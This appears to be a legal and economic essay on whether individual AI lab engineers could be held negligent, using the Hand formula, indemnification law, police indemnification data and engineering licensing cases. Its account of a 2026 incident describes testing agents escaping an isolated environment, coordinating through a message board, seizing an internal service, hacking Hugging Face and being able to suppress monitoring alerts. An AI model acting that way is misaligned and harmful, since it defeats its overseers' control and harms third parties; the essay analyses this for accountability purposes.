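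The main objection to this is that nobody has settled what careful work on a frontier model looks like. Choi points out that software developers have argued for decades about reasonable practice without agreeing. The US government's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework is not much help, because it leaves the choice of measures and thresholds to "human judgment" and says that experts disagree about how to measure risk reliably. Two competent evaluators could easily disagree about whether a thousand simulated conversations are enough testing.

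The lack of an established code of practice is a serious problem for a plaintiff who says that a lab should have tested more. It matters much less when an engineer ignores the lab's own written plan or makes a mistake that any colleague would recognise. Courts have always had to judge new activities before anyone had written a code of practice for them.

### The Hand formula

In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Hand suggested a way to decide such cases. A barge had broken loose in New York harbour and sunk while its attendant was ashore, and the court had to consider whether the barge's owner should have had someone on board. Hand compared the burden of the precaution (B) with the probability of the accident (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Leaving out the precaution is careless if

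B < P × L

Jurors rarely do this arithmetic, but an example shows how much depends on P. Suppose an evaluator skips a test that would have cost $20,000 in staff time and computing, and the harm it was meant to prevent would cost $50 million. The test can prevent the harm only if it finds the fault and the lab then fixes it. If the chance of finding the fault is 50 percent and the chance of then fixing it is 80 percent, the test would prevent the harm 40 percent of the time.

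If the chance of harm without the test is 1 in 100, the test is worth 0.01 × 0.4 × $50 million, or $200,000. That is ten times its $20,000 cost, so skipping it is careless. If the chance is 1 in 2,000, the test is worth $10,000 and skipping it is reasonable. The test's value equals its cost when the chance is 1 in 1,000.

Nobody can estimate the probability of harm from a new model that precisely. Car insurers can draw on millions of past accidents, but a new model has no accident record, and its predecessors' records are a poor guide if it can do things they couldn't. Evaluators can't test every possible prompt either. In *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, the communication scholar Martin Hilbert (2026) puts the number of possible full-length prompts for GPT-4 at about 10 to the power of 640,000. Results also depend on the type of test, as the Raines' figures for single questions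 and longer conversations suggest.

The formula is even less useful for very large harms. If L is $100 billion, a one-in-a-million chance of disaster justifies spending up to $100,000 on prevention, and a one-in-a-thousand chance justifies up to $100 million. Experts whose risk estimates differ that much will disagree about whether almost any precaution was worth taking.

The estimates improve once the public is using a model. Hilbert cites OpenAI's estimate that 0.07 percent of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 900 million weekly users, that is 630,000 people. This doesn't mean ChatGPT made them ill, but staff who know the figure can't call a conversation with a user in crisis a remote possibility. It should therefore be easier to prove carelessness in monitoring a model after launch than in testing it beforehand.

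### Three hypothetical employees

Suppose an evaluator has to test how a model handles long conversations about self-harm. The evaluator skips the test to meet a deadline, and a user later dies after such a conversation.

At another lab, an infrastructure engineer sets up an isolated environment for testing a model's hacking skills but leaves it connected to the internet by mistake. The model breaks into another company's servers.

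At a third lab, a safety team asks to delay a release by two weeks, and a manager refuses. The model then gives a user medical advice that causes a serious injury.

| Element | Evaluator | Infrastructure engineer | Manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | Open to dispute | Clear | Clear |
| Breach | Depends on whether colleagues knew about the gap | Strong | Depends on why the team wanted more time |
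| Causation | Weak | Strong, unless the model had another way out | Strong if the team had already found the fault |
| Injury | Clear | Doubtful | Clear |

The evaluator didn't create the danger but failed to look for it. The law is slower to impose a duty to protect people from a danger that someone else created, although Choi notes that a person can take on such a duty or acquire one by adding to the risk. The family would argue that the evaluator took on this duty by accepting a job meant to protect users, and the evaluator would reply that the duty was to the employer.

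If the evaluator skipped a test and wrote "not run" in the report, whoever approved the release knew about the gap, and many careful people would have done so under the same deadline. Writing "passed" would be far worse, because it would deceive the approver.

Even then, causation is difficult to prove. The family has to show that the test would probably have prevented the death. Suppose there was a 70 percent chance that the test would have revealed the fault and, if it did, a 70 percent chance that the lab would have fixed it in time. Each step is likely, but the chance of both is 49 percent, and a civil claim requires more than 50 percent.

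The infrastructure engineer's mistake is much harder to excuse. Checking the connection would have taken minutes, and the danger is no longer hypothetical. In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had also hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Blaming the model's unpredictability would probably fail as a defense too. But the other company may have lost only the money it spent cleaning up its servers and replacing passwords. Some courts have made an exception to the economic loss rule for data breaches, but others might dismiss the claim, so the clearest mistake of the three could lead to no damages.

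The case against the manager depends on what the safety team said. If the team asked for two weeks "to be thorough", the manager was weighing a definite delay against a vague risk, and a jury might sympathise. If it reported that the model gave wrong drug doses, releasing the model anyway might even be gross negligence, an extreme departure from ordinary care. The plaintiff then wouldn't have to prove that two weeks was long enough to fix the fault, because a careful manager would have waited for a fix.

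### The break-in at Hugging Face

The real case from July 2026 has elements of all three. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. Staff had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and they relied on an isolated environment to contain the models. In its technical report, the company describes the warnings that followed.

In late May, an internal team saw agents reaching the internet without permission and one agent using an improvised message board, where agents left notes for one another. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert. The responders on call traced it to a hacking evaluation whose agents were using the message board and moving through the network, but advised that there was no need to stop the run. On July 5, after an internal service crashed, responders found that agents had taken control of it. They shut it down,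 revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses they had found.

Testing resumed on July 7. The next day, agents got out to the internet through a previously unknown flaw, and between July 11 and 13 they broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI detected suspicious activity in its own network on July 19 and alerted Hugging Face the following day.

*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that California's attorney general calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". One of the outside investigators, writing in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, found it astonishing. Both could be right, since Choi explains that a defendant need only have been able to foresee the general kind of harm, not exactly how it would happen. Few people would have predicted that agents would organise themselves through a message board, but it is much more ordinary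 to worry that an agent trained to break into computers might break into the wrong one.

The break-in also became easier to foresee over time. In early May, someone at OpenAI could reasonably have trusted the isolation. By July 5 agents had already reached the internet and seized an internal service, so the restart two days later is the easiest decision to criticise. In its defence, staff had blocked every route they knew about. But the agents had spent weeks looking for ways around their restrictions, and blocking those routes did not stop them from looking for others. Pausing for another week would have been a small burden compared with the harm from the break-in.

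Whoever approved the restart may not have known all this. OpenAI reports that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not understand the significance of the message board at the time. That would help them against an accusation of recklessness, but less against a claim of negligence, because a reasonable leader makes sure such information reaches them.

For the responders on June 27, by contrast, stopping one evaluation would have been a small burden, so on Hand's reasoning even a modest risk would have justified it. But they may have believed that the agents could not get out, and other people had made the sighting in May. OpenAI says that some signals could have prompted an earlier response, but only "with the benefit of hindsight". A jury would have to put hindsight aside, which is hard. The jury consultant Jorge Monroy, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate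 Liability, Responsibility*, warns that jurors may treat an AI system's unexpected conduct as foreseeable evidence that its safeguards were inadequate. A plaintiff would also have to show that stopping the June run would have led to a wider halt, since the break-in happened during evaluations in July.

The people who designed the tests may be more open to a charge of negligence. OpenAI concluded that guardrails it already uses in its public products would have detected the agents' behaviour as unsafe. Blocking the agents would have spoiled the measurement, but a system that only alerted staff probably would not have. Because the company already had the guardrails, adding such a system would have been a small burden.

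Hugging Face itself would have trouble showing an injury, because its loss may be only financial. Axios reports that the agents obtained credentials and some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. California's public nuisance claim against OpenAI avoids this problem because the state can seek an order against a danger to the public without proving that a particular victim is entitled to damages or identifying a careless employee.

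### The problem of many hands

In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson used the phrase "the problem of many hands" for outcomes that involve so many people that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. The break-in is a good example. According to Axios, OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded the models for getting round obstacles by unintended means, so the people who trained them played a part. Others designed the test environment, switched off the safeguards, spotted the early signs, advised against stopping the June run or approved the restart. Each of them may have made a defensible decision with the information they had.

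Hilbert suggests tracing responsibility through the stages of an AI system's life: choosing its objective, training, deployment, use and later oversight. People make deliberate choices at every stage, and Hilbert would divide liability according to how specific their intentions were and how foreseeable the harm was. He concedes that dividing it among the many people who build one system remains an open problem. His stages mostly separate companies from one another and from users, but a single stage inside a lab can involve hundreds of people. An engineer can also choose a training objective deliberately without being careless.

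The but-for test of causation can produce odd results in large teams. Suppose a lab has three layers of protection, each strong enough to contain a model alone, and three people carelessly disable one each. If any of them had been careful, nothing would have happened, so under the test all three caused the harm. But if three people each carelessly leave a different security gap, and any one gap is enough for the model to escape, each can say that it would have escaped anyway. Courts sometimes relax the test to avoid that result, but someone whose gap the model never used would still have a good defence.

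A court can also require each member of a team to explain their part in an injury. In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), a patient woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder and could not know which of the doctors and nurses had caused it. California's Supreme Court let him sue all of them and expected each to account for their own conduct. Courts have seldom applied this rule outside medicine. If they applied it to AI labs, engineers who had done nothing wrong would have to prove it, and the staff behind a frontier model is far larger than a surgical team.

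It's easier to hold the company responsible. It employed both the team that saw the agents in May and the responders who investigated in June, and it can be careless in failing to combine what they knew, even if none of them was careless individually.

### When AI writes the code

AI models now do some of the work that a negligence claim would examine. Ramakrishnan writes that frontier developers use their most powerful models internally, mainly to speed up and automate AI research, and that many hope eventually to automate it entirely. He cites a report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all say their models have already contributed to their own development. As models write more of the code, reviewing it becomes a larger part of an engineer's job.

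Suppose an AI model had written the faulty settings that left the test environment connected to the internet, and the infrastructure engineer had only approved them after a quick look. The engineer would still owe the same duty because they put the settings into use. Ramakrishnan notes that a California law also prevents defendants from arguing in their defence that an AI system acted autonomously. The plaintiff would still have to prove that the review was careless.

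Careful review is harder to define than it used to be. If an engineer using AI produces 40 times as much code as before, a colleague who once needed an hour to read a day's output would need 40 hours, so a reasonable reviewer has to choose what to read closely. A change to the colour of a chart can go through on automated tests alone. But a person should read the network settings for an environment that holds a model trained to hack, and someone should also try to reach the internet from inside that environment before the test begins.

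AI also makes checking cheaper. If another model can review a change for a few dollars, the burden of that precaution is almost zero, and Hand's formula leaves little excuse for skipping it. But an AI reviewer might miss the same faults as the model that wrote the code. According to Boone, California's complaint also cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off. An engineer who knew that and relied only on an AI monitor to guard a dangerous test would have trouble arguing that this was reasonable.

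A customary care standard would give engineers little guidance here, because the custom is so new. If most labs let staff approve code they haven't read, that could become the accepted practice, and jurors couldn't reject it. Under a reasonable care standard, jurors could ask whether the lab should have produced less code or hired more reviewers. An engineer can choose which code changes to read first, but usually can't control how many arrive each day.

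## Who would pay, and does it matter?

Even if a family proved that a particular engineer was careless, the employer would probably pay the damages, because it may have promised to cover its staff or have a legal duty to do so. Economists have found that, under simplified assumptions, it doesn't matter which of the two the law holds responsible.

### When the choice makes no difference

Suppose an engineer's mistake costs a stranger $100,000, and both the engineer and the employer could easily pay. If the law makes only the engineer liable, the employer can agree to cover such losses in return for slightly lower pay. If the law makes the employer liable, the contract can require the engineer to repay them. Either way, they can agree on the same split, so the engineer has the same reasons to be careful.

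*The Economics of Vicarious Liability* (Sykes, 1984) credits this argument to earlier work, including a 1982 article by the legal scholar Lewis Kornhauser. The argument requires that both sides can pay any damages and can negotiate at little cost. *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability* (Kraakman, 1998), a survey of the field, repeats these two conditions.

If the engineer and the company bargain, Sykes expects the company to take on most of the risk. A large employer can pool the risk of many employees' mistakes, its shareholders own other stocks, and one insurance policy is cheaper than hundreds. An engineer who could lose a house over any release would want much higher pay.

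A company that carries the risk has to keep its staff careful by other means. If it can see what they do, this is easy, because it can give orders and dismiss anyone who disobeys. If it can see only whether an accident happened, it has to tie pay to accidents, which shifts the risk back to the engineer. AI testing is somewhere in between, because a lab can check whether an evaluation ran, but it is much harder to check whether the evaluator thought hard enough about what to test.

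Neither condition is realistic for AI labs. Sykes points out that negotiating over an unlikely accident may not be worth anyone's time and cites evidence that employers very rarely try to recover damages from an employee, even when they are entitled to. The bigger problem is that few engineers could pay for a serious accident.

### Engineers who can't pay

A defendant who is too poor to pay the damages owed is called judgment-proof. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) explains that someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that costs $100,000 like one that costs $30,000, because they lose everything in both cases. They will therefore take too little care, and may take up dangerous activities that they would avoid if they had to pay in full.

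If the law held only the employee liable, the employer could gain when the employee couldn't pay the full damages. Sykes calculates this gain as the damages the employee can't pay, multiplied by the chance of owing them. Suppose an engineer with $4 million works on a model that has a 1 percent chance of causing $400 million of harm. If the harm occurred, victims would bear the other $396 million, so the company and the engineer would together avoid an expected cost of $3.96 million. Companies do seem to respond to this incentive. *Optimal Structure of Penalties with Judgment-Proof Injurers* (Pommey, 2026) cites a 1990 study that found large firms leaving risky manufacturing to small firms with few assets. The equivalent for an AI lab would be to give its most dangerous tests to a contractor with few assets.

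This is a strong reason to keep the company liable, as current law does. It is less clear whether making the engineer liable too would add anything.

### One skipped test

Suppose a test would delay a launch and cost an engineer $50,000 in bonus pay, but would cut the chance of a $400 million harm from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, saving $2 million on average. A company that is liable for the harm and can pay for it will want the test, because it could reimburse the engineer and still be $1.95 million better off on average.

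Now suppose the engineer makes the decision and the company leaves the bonus as it is. An uninsured engineer with $4 million can't lose more than that, so the test saves the engineer on average 0.5 percent of $4 million, or $20,000, and the engineer skips it. If the engineer could instead lose a licence worth $15 million over a career, the test would save $75,000, and the engineer would run it. But several people usually work on a release, and an investigation may not identify the right one. If the engineer would be held responsible only one time in five, the saving falls to $15,000, and the engineer skips the test again.

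| Who decides | What they could lose | Chance of being held responsible | Average saving from the test | Do they run it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | $400 million | Certain | $2 million | Yes |
| Engineer without a licence | $4 million | Certain | $20,000 | No |
| Engineer with a licence | $15 million | Certain | $75,000 | Yes |
| Engineer with a licence | $15 million | One in five | $15,000 | No |

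Liability would outweigh the bonus only if the engineer faced a certain loss of $10 million after an accident, or a one-in-five chance of losing $50 million. The engineer's savings and licence are together worth only $19 million, so a $50 million loss is not possible.

The one-in-five figure is invented, but it illustrates the problem of many hands. Kraakman notes that a liable company, unlike an outsider, can investigate internally. If it still can't identify the person responsible, it can improve training or hire more carefully, which a lawsuit against an individual would not achieve.

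The example assumes that the engineer pays whenever there is an accident. Under a negligence rule, running the test would clear the engineer of liability, which Shavell argues strengthens the incentive to take care. The savings in the three engineer rows would double, to $40,000, $150,000 and $30,000, but the decisions would stay the same. Even those figures are too high, because a plaintiff has to show that the test would more likely than not have prevented the accident, and a test that only halves the risk has just a 50% chance of having done so.

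A licensing board could avoid both difficulties by punishing the skipped test itself. If an engineer stood to lose a licence worth $15 million, a one-in-300 chance of being caught would be enough to outweigh the bonus. It would be even cheaper for the company to stop paying people to launch on time.

### Penalties that a company can't impose

The best economic case for punishing employees assumes that the company is already liable for everything. Polinsky and Shavell argue in *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment* (1993) that even a company that wants its staff to be careful may not be able to punish them enough, because employees it dismisses can find other jobs and employees it sues can pay only what they own.

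In their example, an accident would cost $500,000. Its probability is 4 percent if an employee is careless and 1 percent if the employee spends $2,000 worth of effort on care, so care reduces accident costs by $15,000 on average. The company's harshest penalty is to withhold the year's pay. An employee who needs $30,000 to take the job gets a salary of $32,323, payable only if nothing goes wrong. After subtracting the $2,000 of effort, a careful employee gets $30,000 on average, while a careless one gets $31,030, so the employee is careless.

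The state then adds a $100,000 fine, which it can collect by threatening jail. The salary has to rise to $33,333 to make up for the risk. A careful employee still averages $30,000, but a careless one now averages only $28,000. The company's total cost per employee, including expected damages, falls from $50,000 to $38,000. Because the company already pays for the fine through higher salaries, Polinsky and Shavell would then cut its damages by the amount of the fine, which lowers its cost to $37,000.

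They also recommend different rules for the company and its employees. The company should pay for every accident, so that its prices reflect the harm it causes, while employees should be penalized only if they were negligent. In a lab, the company would pay if a well-tested model hurt someone, but an evaluator who had done the work properly would face no penalty.

Pommey seems to reach the opposite conclusion. In his model, a regulator divides a penalty between a company and an employee who may be unable to pay. The larger the employee's share, the less care the employee takes, so a regulator who wants as few accidents as possible should put the whole penalty on the company. The conclusions differ because in Polinsky and Shavell's model the state can reach something that the company can't. In Pommey's, the company can already take everything the employee owns, so giving the employee a share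 of the penalty only lowers their total expected payment.

AI labs fit Pommey's assumptions better where money is concerned. Many of their engineers would forfeit stock if dismissed, and that stock may be worth far more than a year's salary, so the company can already impose a heavy financial penalty. But only the state can revoke a licence, ban someone from an industry or imprison them. Polinsky and Shavell would use prison only if the accidents it prevents justify its cost to society, and a prison term for a software mistake would rarely meet that test.

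Their argument also assumes employees are indifferent to risk. But engineers would worry about a small chance of ruin and might refuse to release useful products. Kraakman cites the argument that moving liability from individuals to the company protects it from this excessive caution.

Personal penalties have a different purpose if the company can't pay either. Shavell describes a utility with $100 million in assets that decides to build a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses, because it can lose no more than it has. An AI lab that could cause losses greater than its value is in the same position, and it would not push its staff to be careful enough. Kraakman describes a similar problem with senior managers who commit fraud to save their jobs at a failing company. Damages against the company do little to deter them, because they may not expect to be there when it pays. In both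 cases the argument for personal penalties is strongest for the people who run the company, since they decide how much risk it takes.

### Rules that move the bill back to the employer

These calculations assume that the engineer pays, and several laws make that unlikely. Most leading American labs are based in California, where an employer must cover "all necessary expenditures or losses" that employees incur as a direct consequence of doing their jobs. *Labor Code section 2802* (Public.Law) extends this duty to losses from obeying the employer's unlawful directions, unless the employee believed at the time that the directions were unlawful.

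Sarchet, Wiseman and Ostrem write in *California Appellate Court Rejects Automatic Attorneys' Fees to an Employee* that the duty includes legal fees if a customer or another outsider sues an employee over something within the job. The ruling in their title concerned an employer that had itself sued its employee, and the appeal court held that the employee had no automatic right to recover fees. California also voids any agreement to give up the protection of section 2802. A lab and its engineers therefore can't freely choose who bears the loss, although the economists' equivalence argument depends on that freedom.

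The infrastructure engineer who forgot to disconnect a test environment from the internet would be well protected, because the statute makes no exception for ordinary carelessness. An evaluator who recorded a pass for a test that never ran would have weaker protection, since the lab could argue that falsifying a report was not part of the job.

The exception could also apply to conscientious people. Suppose two engineers follow the same order to release a model without a legally required test. One never thinks about the law. The other emails a manager to say that the release looks illegal, then releases the model anyway. The employer has to cover the first engineer but may refuse to cover the second, with the email as its best evidence. The second engineer would be safest refusing the order, as supporters of personal liability want, but the statute also gives engineers a reason not to ask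 whether an order is legal.

Delaware's rules matter because OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations. Section 145 of the state's corporation law lets a company indemnify its directors, officers, employees and other agents. Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 145* explains that the company can pay judgments, fines and settlements in suits by outsiders. It can't pay the judgment in suits that shareholders bring on its behalf. The person must have acted in good faith and reasonably believed that the conduct was in the company's interests, or at least not opposed to them. In a criminal case, they must also have had no reasonable cause to think it was unlawful.

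Delaware law requires a company to repay the legal expenses of directors and officers who successfully defend themselves, but ordinary employees can insist on this only if the company has promised it, for example in its bylaws. The blog Delaware Litigation notes that even specialists often don't know that such a promise can give employees the same mandatory protection. An engineer at a lab outside California would need to read the bylaws to see whether they are covered.

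Directors' and officers' insurance can also pay for executives where the company can't, for instance because it is bankrupt or because shareholders have won a judgment. These policies usually exclude claims for bodily injury, so a chief executive sued by a bereaved family would probably have to rely on the company's promise to pay or its general liability policy. They also usually exclude deliberate fraud and crime, though often only after a court has made a final finding. Since 2022 Delaware companies have been able to provide this cover through an insurer they own, as LexBlog describes, but the statute requires those policies to exclude deliberate crimes, deliberate fraud and knowing violations of law. California bars any insurer from paying for a policyholder's wilful acts but allows cover for negligence.

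These exceptions all depend on what the person knew or intended. An engineer who was merely careless can usually pass the cost to someone else, even though negligence suits punish carelessness. Gross negligence is harder to classify, because someone can fall far short of ordinary care without knowing that they are breaking the law.

### What police officers actually pay

For decades, American police officers have been personally liable for violating people's civil rights. The Supreme Court has assumed that officers pay the damages themselves, and it gave them a strong legal defence partly because it feared that lawsuits would make them timid. *Police Indemnification* (Schwartz, 2014) examines how much officers actually paid.

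She sent public records requests to the country's 70 largest law enforcement agencies and to 70 small and medium-sized ones, asking how much they had spent on settlements and judgments from 2006 to 2011 and whether any officer had contributed. She followed up with interviews and emails, and after more than a year had usable answers from 44 of the large agencies and 37 of the others. These 81 agencies employed about a fifth of the country's officers.

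In the 44 large jurisdictions, plaintiffs won or settled about 9,225 civil rights cases and received more than $730 million. Police officers contributed in 0.41 percent of the cases and paid 0.02 percent of the money, less than $200,000 in total. They paid none of the $3.9 million that juries awarded in punitive damages against them. In the smaller jurisdictions, no officer paid anything.

The few police officers who did pay seldom paid much. New York accounted for 34 of the cases, and the median payment there was $2,125, according to Route Fifty's *When Cops Violate Civil Rights, It's City Taxpayers Who Pay* (2014). Only one New York officer paid an entire $16,500 settlement, after his dog attacked someone while he was off duty.

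The written rules made little difference. Governments paid even where a law or policy forbade it, and even when they had disciplined, dismissed or prosecuted the officer. El Paso had a formal policy of not indemnifying its police but still settled cases on their behalf. Some government lawyers threatened to withhold payment to get plaintiffs to accept less, but their governments paid anyway.

Many agencies did not give usable answers and could have treated their officers differently, but the difference would have to be very large to change the overall picture. It is harder to say how far the findings apply to AI labs. Cities pay with taxpayers' money, and a private company might be less generous, especially to an engineer who had since joined a competitor. But California's statute would oblige a lab to pay in many cases, and a lab that refused to cover its staff would find it harder to recruit.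 A law meant to make AI engineers pay out of their own pockets would probably need an explicit ban on indemnification, and Schwartz's results suggest that employers would look for ways around it.

### Costs that an employer can't repay

Defenders of personal liability reply that a lawsuit is unpleasant even when somebody else pays. Schwartz writes that police officers might fear a pending suit because it can make it harder to get a loan or sell a house, harm their careers, and take up time and attention with document requests, depositions and court appearances. Someone who has never been through a lawsuit may also overestimate the chance of having to pay. John Jeffries, a law professor who taught police officers at the FBI Academy, was struck by how much they hated being sued, even when they were sure they wouldn't have to pay.

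The evidence that this dislike changes behaviour is weak. In a survey of 50 Pennsylvania officers that Schwartz cites, 62 percent believed that lawsuits deter police. But when the researcher asked what they thought about during a traffic stop or similar encounter, 87 percent of the state police and all of the university police did not list lawsuits among their top ten thoughts. Researchers in Cincinnati, who combined surveys with observation of thousands of encounters, found that officers who had been sued before behaved more aggressively than those who hadn't. That doesn't mean lawsuits cause aggression, since aggressive officers are more likely to be sued. The legal defence that officers receive may also partly explain why they think so little about lawsuits.

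Engineers could react more strongly than police officers, because a team planning a test has days to consider the legal risk, while an officer at a traffic stop has seconds to decide. Schwartz's earlier research also found that many police departments knew little about the suits against their own officers. Every AI lab would hear about the first engineer a family sued by name, and so would the engineer's future employers.

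Even so, this fear could have only a limited effect. Suppose an engineer would pay $500,000 to avoid being sued, apart from any damages. In the earlier example, the test would reduce the expected cost of a lawsuit by 0.5 percent of that, or $2,500, far less than a $50,000 bonus. But $2,500 would easily justify a ten-minute check that a test environment has no internet connection. Fear of being sued should therefore do most to encourage easy precautions that one person controls, and least to encourage expensive ones such as delaying a launch, unless people greatly overestimate the risk.

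### Insurance for individual developers

The malpractice policies that Choi envisioned for AI professionals did not exist when he wrote in 2024, and it is unclear whether any insurer had begun to sell one by late 2026. Insurers have had little reason to, since hardly anyone has sued an individual developer. In IT Brew's *Who's accountable when there's an AI disaster*, from November 2025, the software executive Tim Sanders expected companies to be held liable, and a single employee only for "gross individual negligence". That is one businessman's guess, but it is consistent with the lawsuits so far.

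Shavell's work suggests that engineers wouldn't want to buy full cover either. Someone with $30,000 who insures against a $100,000 liability spends 70 percent of the premium on losses that would otherwise fall on the victim. For the engineer with $4 million who might cause $400 million of harm, the share is 99 percent. At a 1 percent risk, a fair premium would be $4 million, everything the engineer owns. A smaller policy could still be worth buying for its legal defence. Careful people in a negligence system need insurance mainly because courts make mistakes, and mistakes are likely while nobody agrees on what careful AI work involves.

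A government could make insurance compulsory, as many do for drivers. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) finds that compulsory insurance tends to make people more careful if insurers can observe their care, and less careful otherwise. It can also shut out people with few assets, such as an independent researcher or a founder with no investors. An insurer could ask for logs to confirm that a lab had run its tests, and charge more if it hadn't. But judging whether they were the right tests would take experts whom the labs are also trying to hire.

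If employers bought liability insurance for their engineers, they would again be paying for the engineers' mistakes. But an insurer with access to the test records could at least charge careless labs more.

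## What has licensing done for safety in engineering?

An employer can pay an engineer's damages but can't restore a licence that a board has revoked. American civil engineers have worked under the threat of losing their licences for about a century, so their history is a good place to look for how licensing might affect an AI lab.

### How a professional engineer's licence works

Each state licenses its own professional engineers (PEs). A candidate usually earns a four-year engineering degree from an accredited programme, passes an exam on fundamentals, works for four years under a licensed engineer, and passes a second exam on professional practice, according to a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport and pipeline accidents.

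The licence gets its force from the seal, a personal stamp that the engineer puts on drawings. A PE generally has to approve and stamp the plans for roads, bridges, dams and the structure of buildings. Only an engineer in "responsible charge" may do so, meaning someone who controls the engineering decisions by making them or supervising the people who do. Stamping the plans makes the engineer personally accountable for the work. PEs also accept a code of ethics that puts public safety first, and a state board can suspend or revoke the licence of anyone who fails in these duties.

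Most American engineers have no such licence. *The Influence of Licensing Engineers on Their Labor Market* (Hur, Kleiner and Wang, 2018) traces this to an early twentieth-century bargain. Wyoming passed the first licensing law in 1907, when untrained water speculators were calling themselves engineers. Employers elsewhere resisted strict rules but accepted licensing if they could still use unlicensed people for most tasks. The resulting industrial exemption lets a company's own staff do engineering work without a licence in most states.

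In 2012, 31 percent of civil engineers had a licence, compared with 9 percent of both electrical and industrial engineers. A bridge designed for a city needs approval from a licensed professional engineer, but car brakes designed for a manufacturer usually do not. Engineers at AI labs are in much the same position as those who design car brakes.

### The New London school explosion

On March 18, 1937, a gas explosion destroyed a school in New London, Texas, and killed nearly 300 students and teachers. To save money, the district had cancelled its gas contract and had a plumber tap an oil company's line of untreated waste gas (Fealy 2026, *New London School Explosion*). The gas had no smell. According to NOAA, the US ocean and atmosphere agency, it leaked into a closed space under the building and ignited when an employee switched on an electric sander.

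Many people thought poor engineering was partly to blame for the 1937 New London school explosion in Texas, according to SNAC's archival history *Texas. Board of Professional Engineers*. That year, the state legislature barred unlicensed people from practising engineering and created what is now the Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors.

The new law probably would not have saved the school. A licence helps only if somebody hires an engineer, and the district used a plumber. It had also ignored its architects' warnings that the building was not designed to vent gas fumes, according to the blog *What was the 1937 Texas School Explosion?* A licensing board can discipline the professionals it licenses, but it has no power over clients who ignore their advice.

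Texas also passed a law requiring gas companies to add a bad smell to their gas, a practice that is now standard in the industry. This dealt directly with the cause of the deaths, because anyone can smell a leak, regardless of who fitted the pipe. *Disasters in U.S. schools* (2019) calls it the most important result of the explosion. Lawsuits for damages achieved much less. Families filed more than seventy, but few came to trial, and the judge dismissed those for lack of evidence.

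### The Hyatt Regency walkways

The engineers of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City were licensed. On July 17, 1981, two suspended walkways fell into the hotel's lobby while between 1,500 and 2,000 people were there, according to the Missouri Court of Appeals in *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors* (1988). Together, the walkways weighed 142,000 pounds.

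The original design hung both walkways from the same steel rods. During construction, the design was changed so that the lower walkway hung from the upper one, which doubled the load on the connections under the upper walkway. According to Sharma, the engineer approved the change verbally and assumed a colleague would catch any mistake.

Missouri's licensing board began proceedings in 1984 against the engineers Jack Gillum and Daniel Duncan and their firm over the Hyatt Regency skywalk collapse. A 27-day hearing led to 442 pages of findings that all three had been grossly negligent, according to STRUCTURE magazine's *The Hyatt Regency Disaster Revisited*. In January 1986, four and a half years after the collapse, the board voted unanimously to revoke both men's licences, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Engineers in Skywalk Collapse Appeal for Return of Licenses*.

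The engineers argued on appeal that no single shortcoming amounted to gross negligence. The court rejected this, so an engineer can lose a licence over a series of lapses even if each one looks minor. A similar rule could matter in an AI lab, where staff might shorten a test, misread an alert and skip a review, none of which looks extreme by itself.

The Hyatt Regency case is good evidence that a board can punish people at the top of a project and have the punishment upheld, but poor evidence that licensing prevents failures. Gillum and Duncan already risked losing their licences, yet nobody checked the connection. The defence that each engineer was responsible only for a separate part suggests that even a licensed professional could misunderstand what the seal meant. A clearer rule might have helped. The revocations may also have made other engineers more careful, but that effect is hard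 to measure because a fault caught in a recheck causes no disaster to count.

### The Merrimack Valley gas explosions

On September 13, 2018, explosions and fires in three Massachusetts towns damaged 131 buildings and killed one person. Columbia Gas delivered gas to homes there at about half a pound per square inch. Automatic valves called regulators reduced the pressure from about 75 pounds per square inch, using readings from sensing lines attached to an old cast-iron main.

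A crew disconnected that main without first moving the sensing lines. As the pressure in the abandoned pipe fell, the regulators opened fully and let high-pressure gas into the neighbourhood. Each regulator station had two regulators as a precaution, but both took readings from the same main, so they failed together.

The crew had followed the company's instructions. The field engineer who wrote them had no PE licence and knew little about the sensing lines, and Massachusetts exempted utilities from needing a licensed engineer's approval. Two months later, NTSB's *Natural Gas Distribution System Project Development and Review (Urgent)* (2018) concluded that a review by every department, together with a PE's seal, would probably have caught the mistake. It recommended ending the exemption, and the governor signed a law to do so within seven weeks.

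This is the strongest of the three cases for licensing, but the NTSB's final report found that two employees with PE licences had reviewed and signed off on the project. Neither was in responsible charge or had to stamp anything. Another manager signed all three reviews of the plans, even though he had emailed colleagues about the need to move the sensing lines.

Supporters of licensing can argue that these signatures meant little because nobody was personally accountable for the whole plan. A sceptic can reply that an engineer's stamp might have been one more signature based on the same incomplete drawings, since neither the company's digital maps nor its regulator drawings showed the lines. The department that had the records took no part in the review. Including it might have been enough without a stamp, but the investigators considered the two measures together.

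Until about four years before the accident, the company also took a simpler precaution by sending a technician with a pressure gauge to watch jobs like this one. It could not explain why it stopped. The investigators asked the federal pipeline regulator to require protection that no single mistake could defeat. Like the odorant in gas, this would work even if the engineer made an error.

The new rule is narrower than "ending the exemption" suggests. The law covers gas work that could pose a material risk to public safety. Regulators' interim guidance required a stamp only for a few "complex jobs", according to the American Public Gas Association (APGA, 2019). Columbia's parent company also did not require stamps for routine jobs, because stamping every standard connection would have delayed the change.

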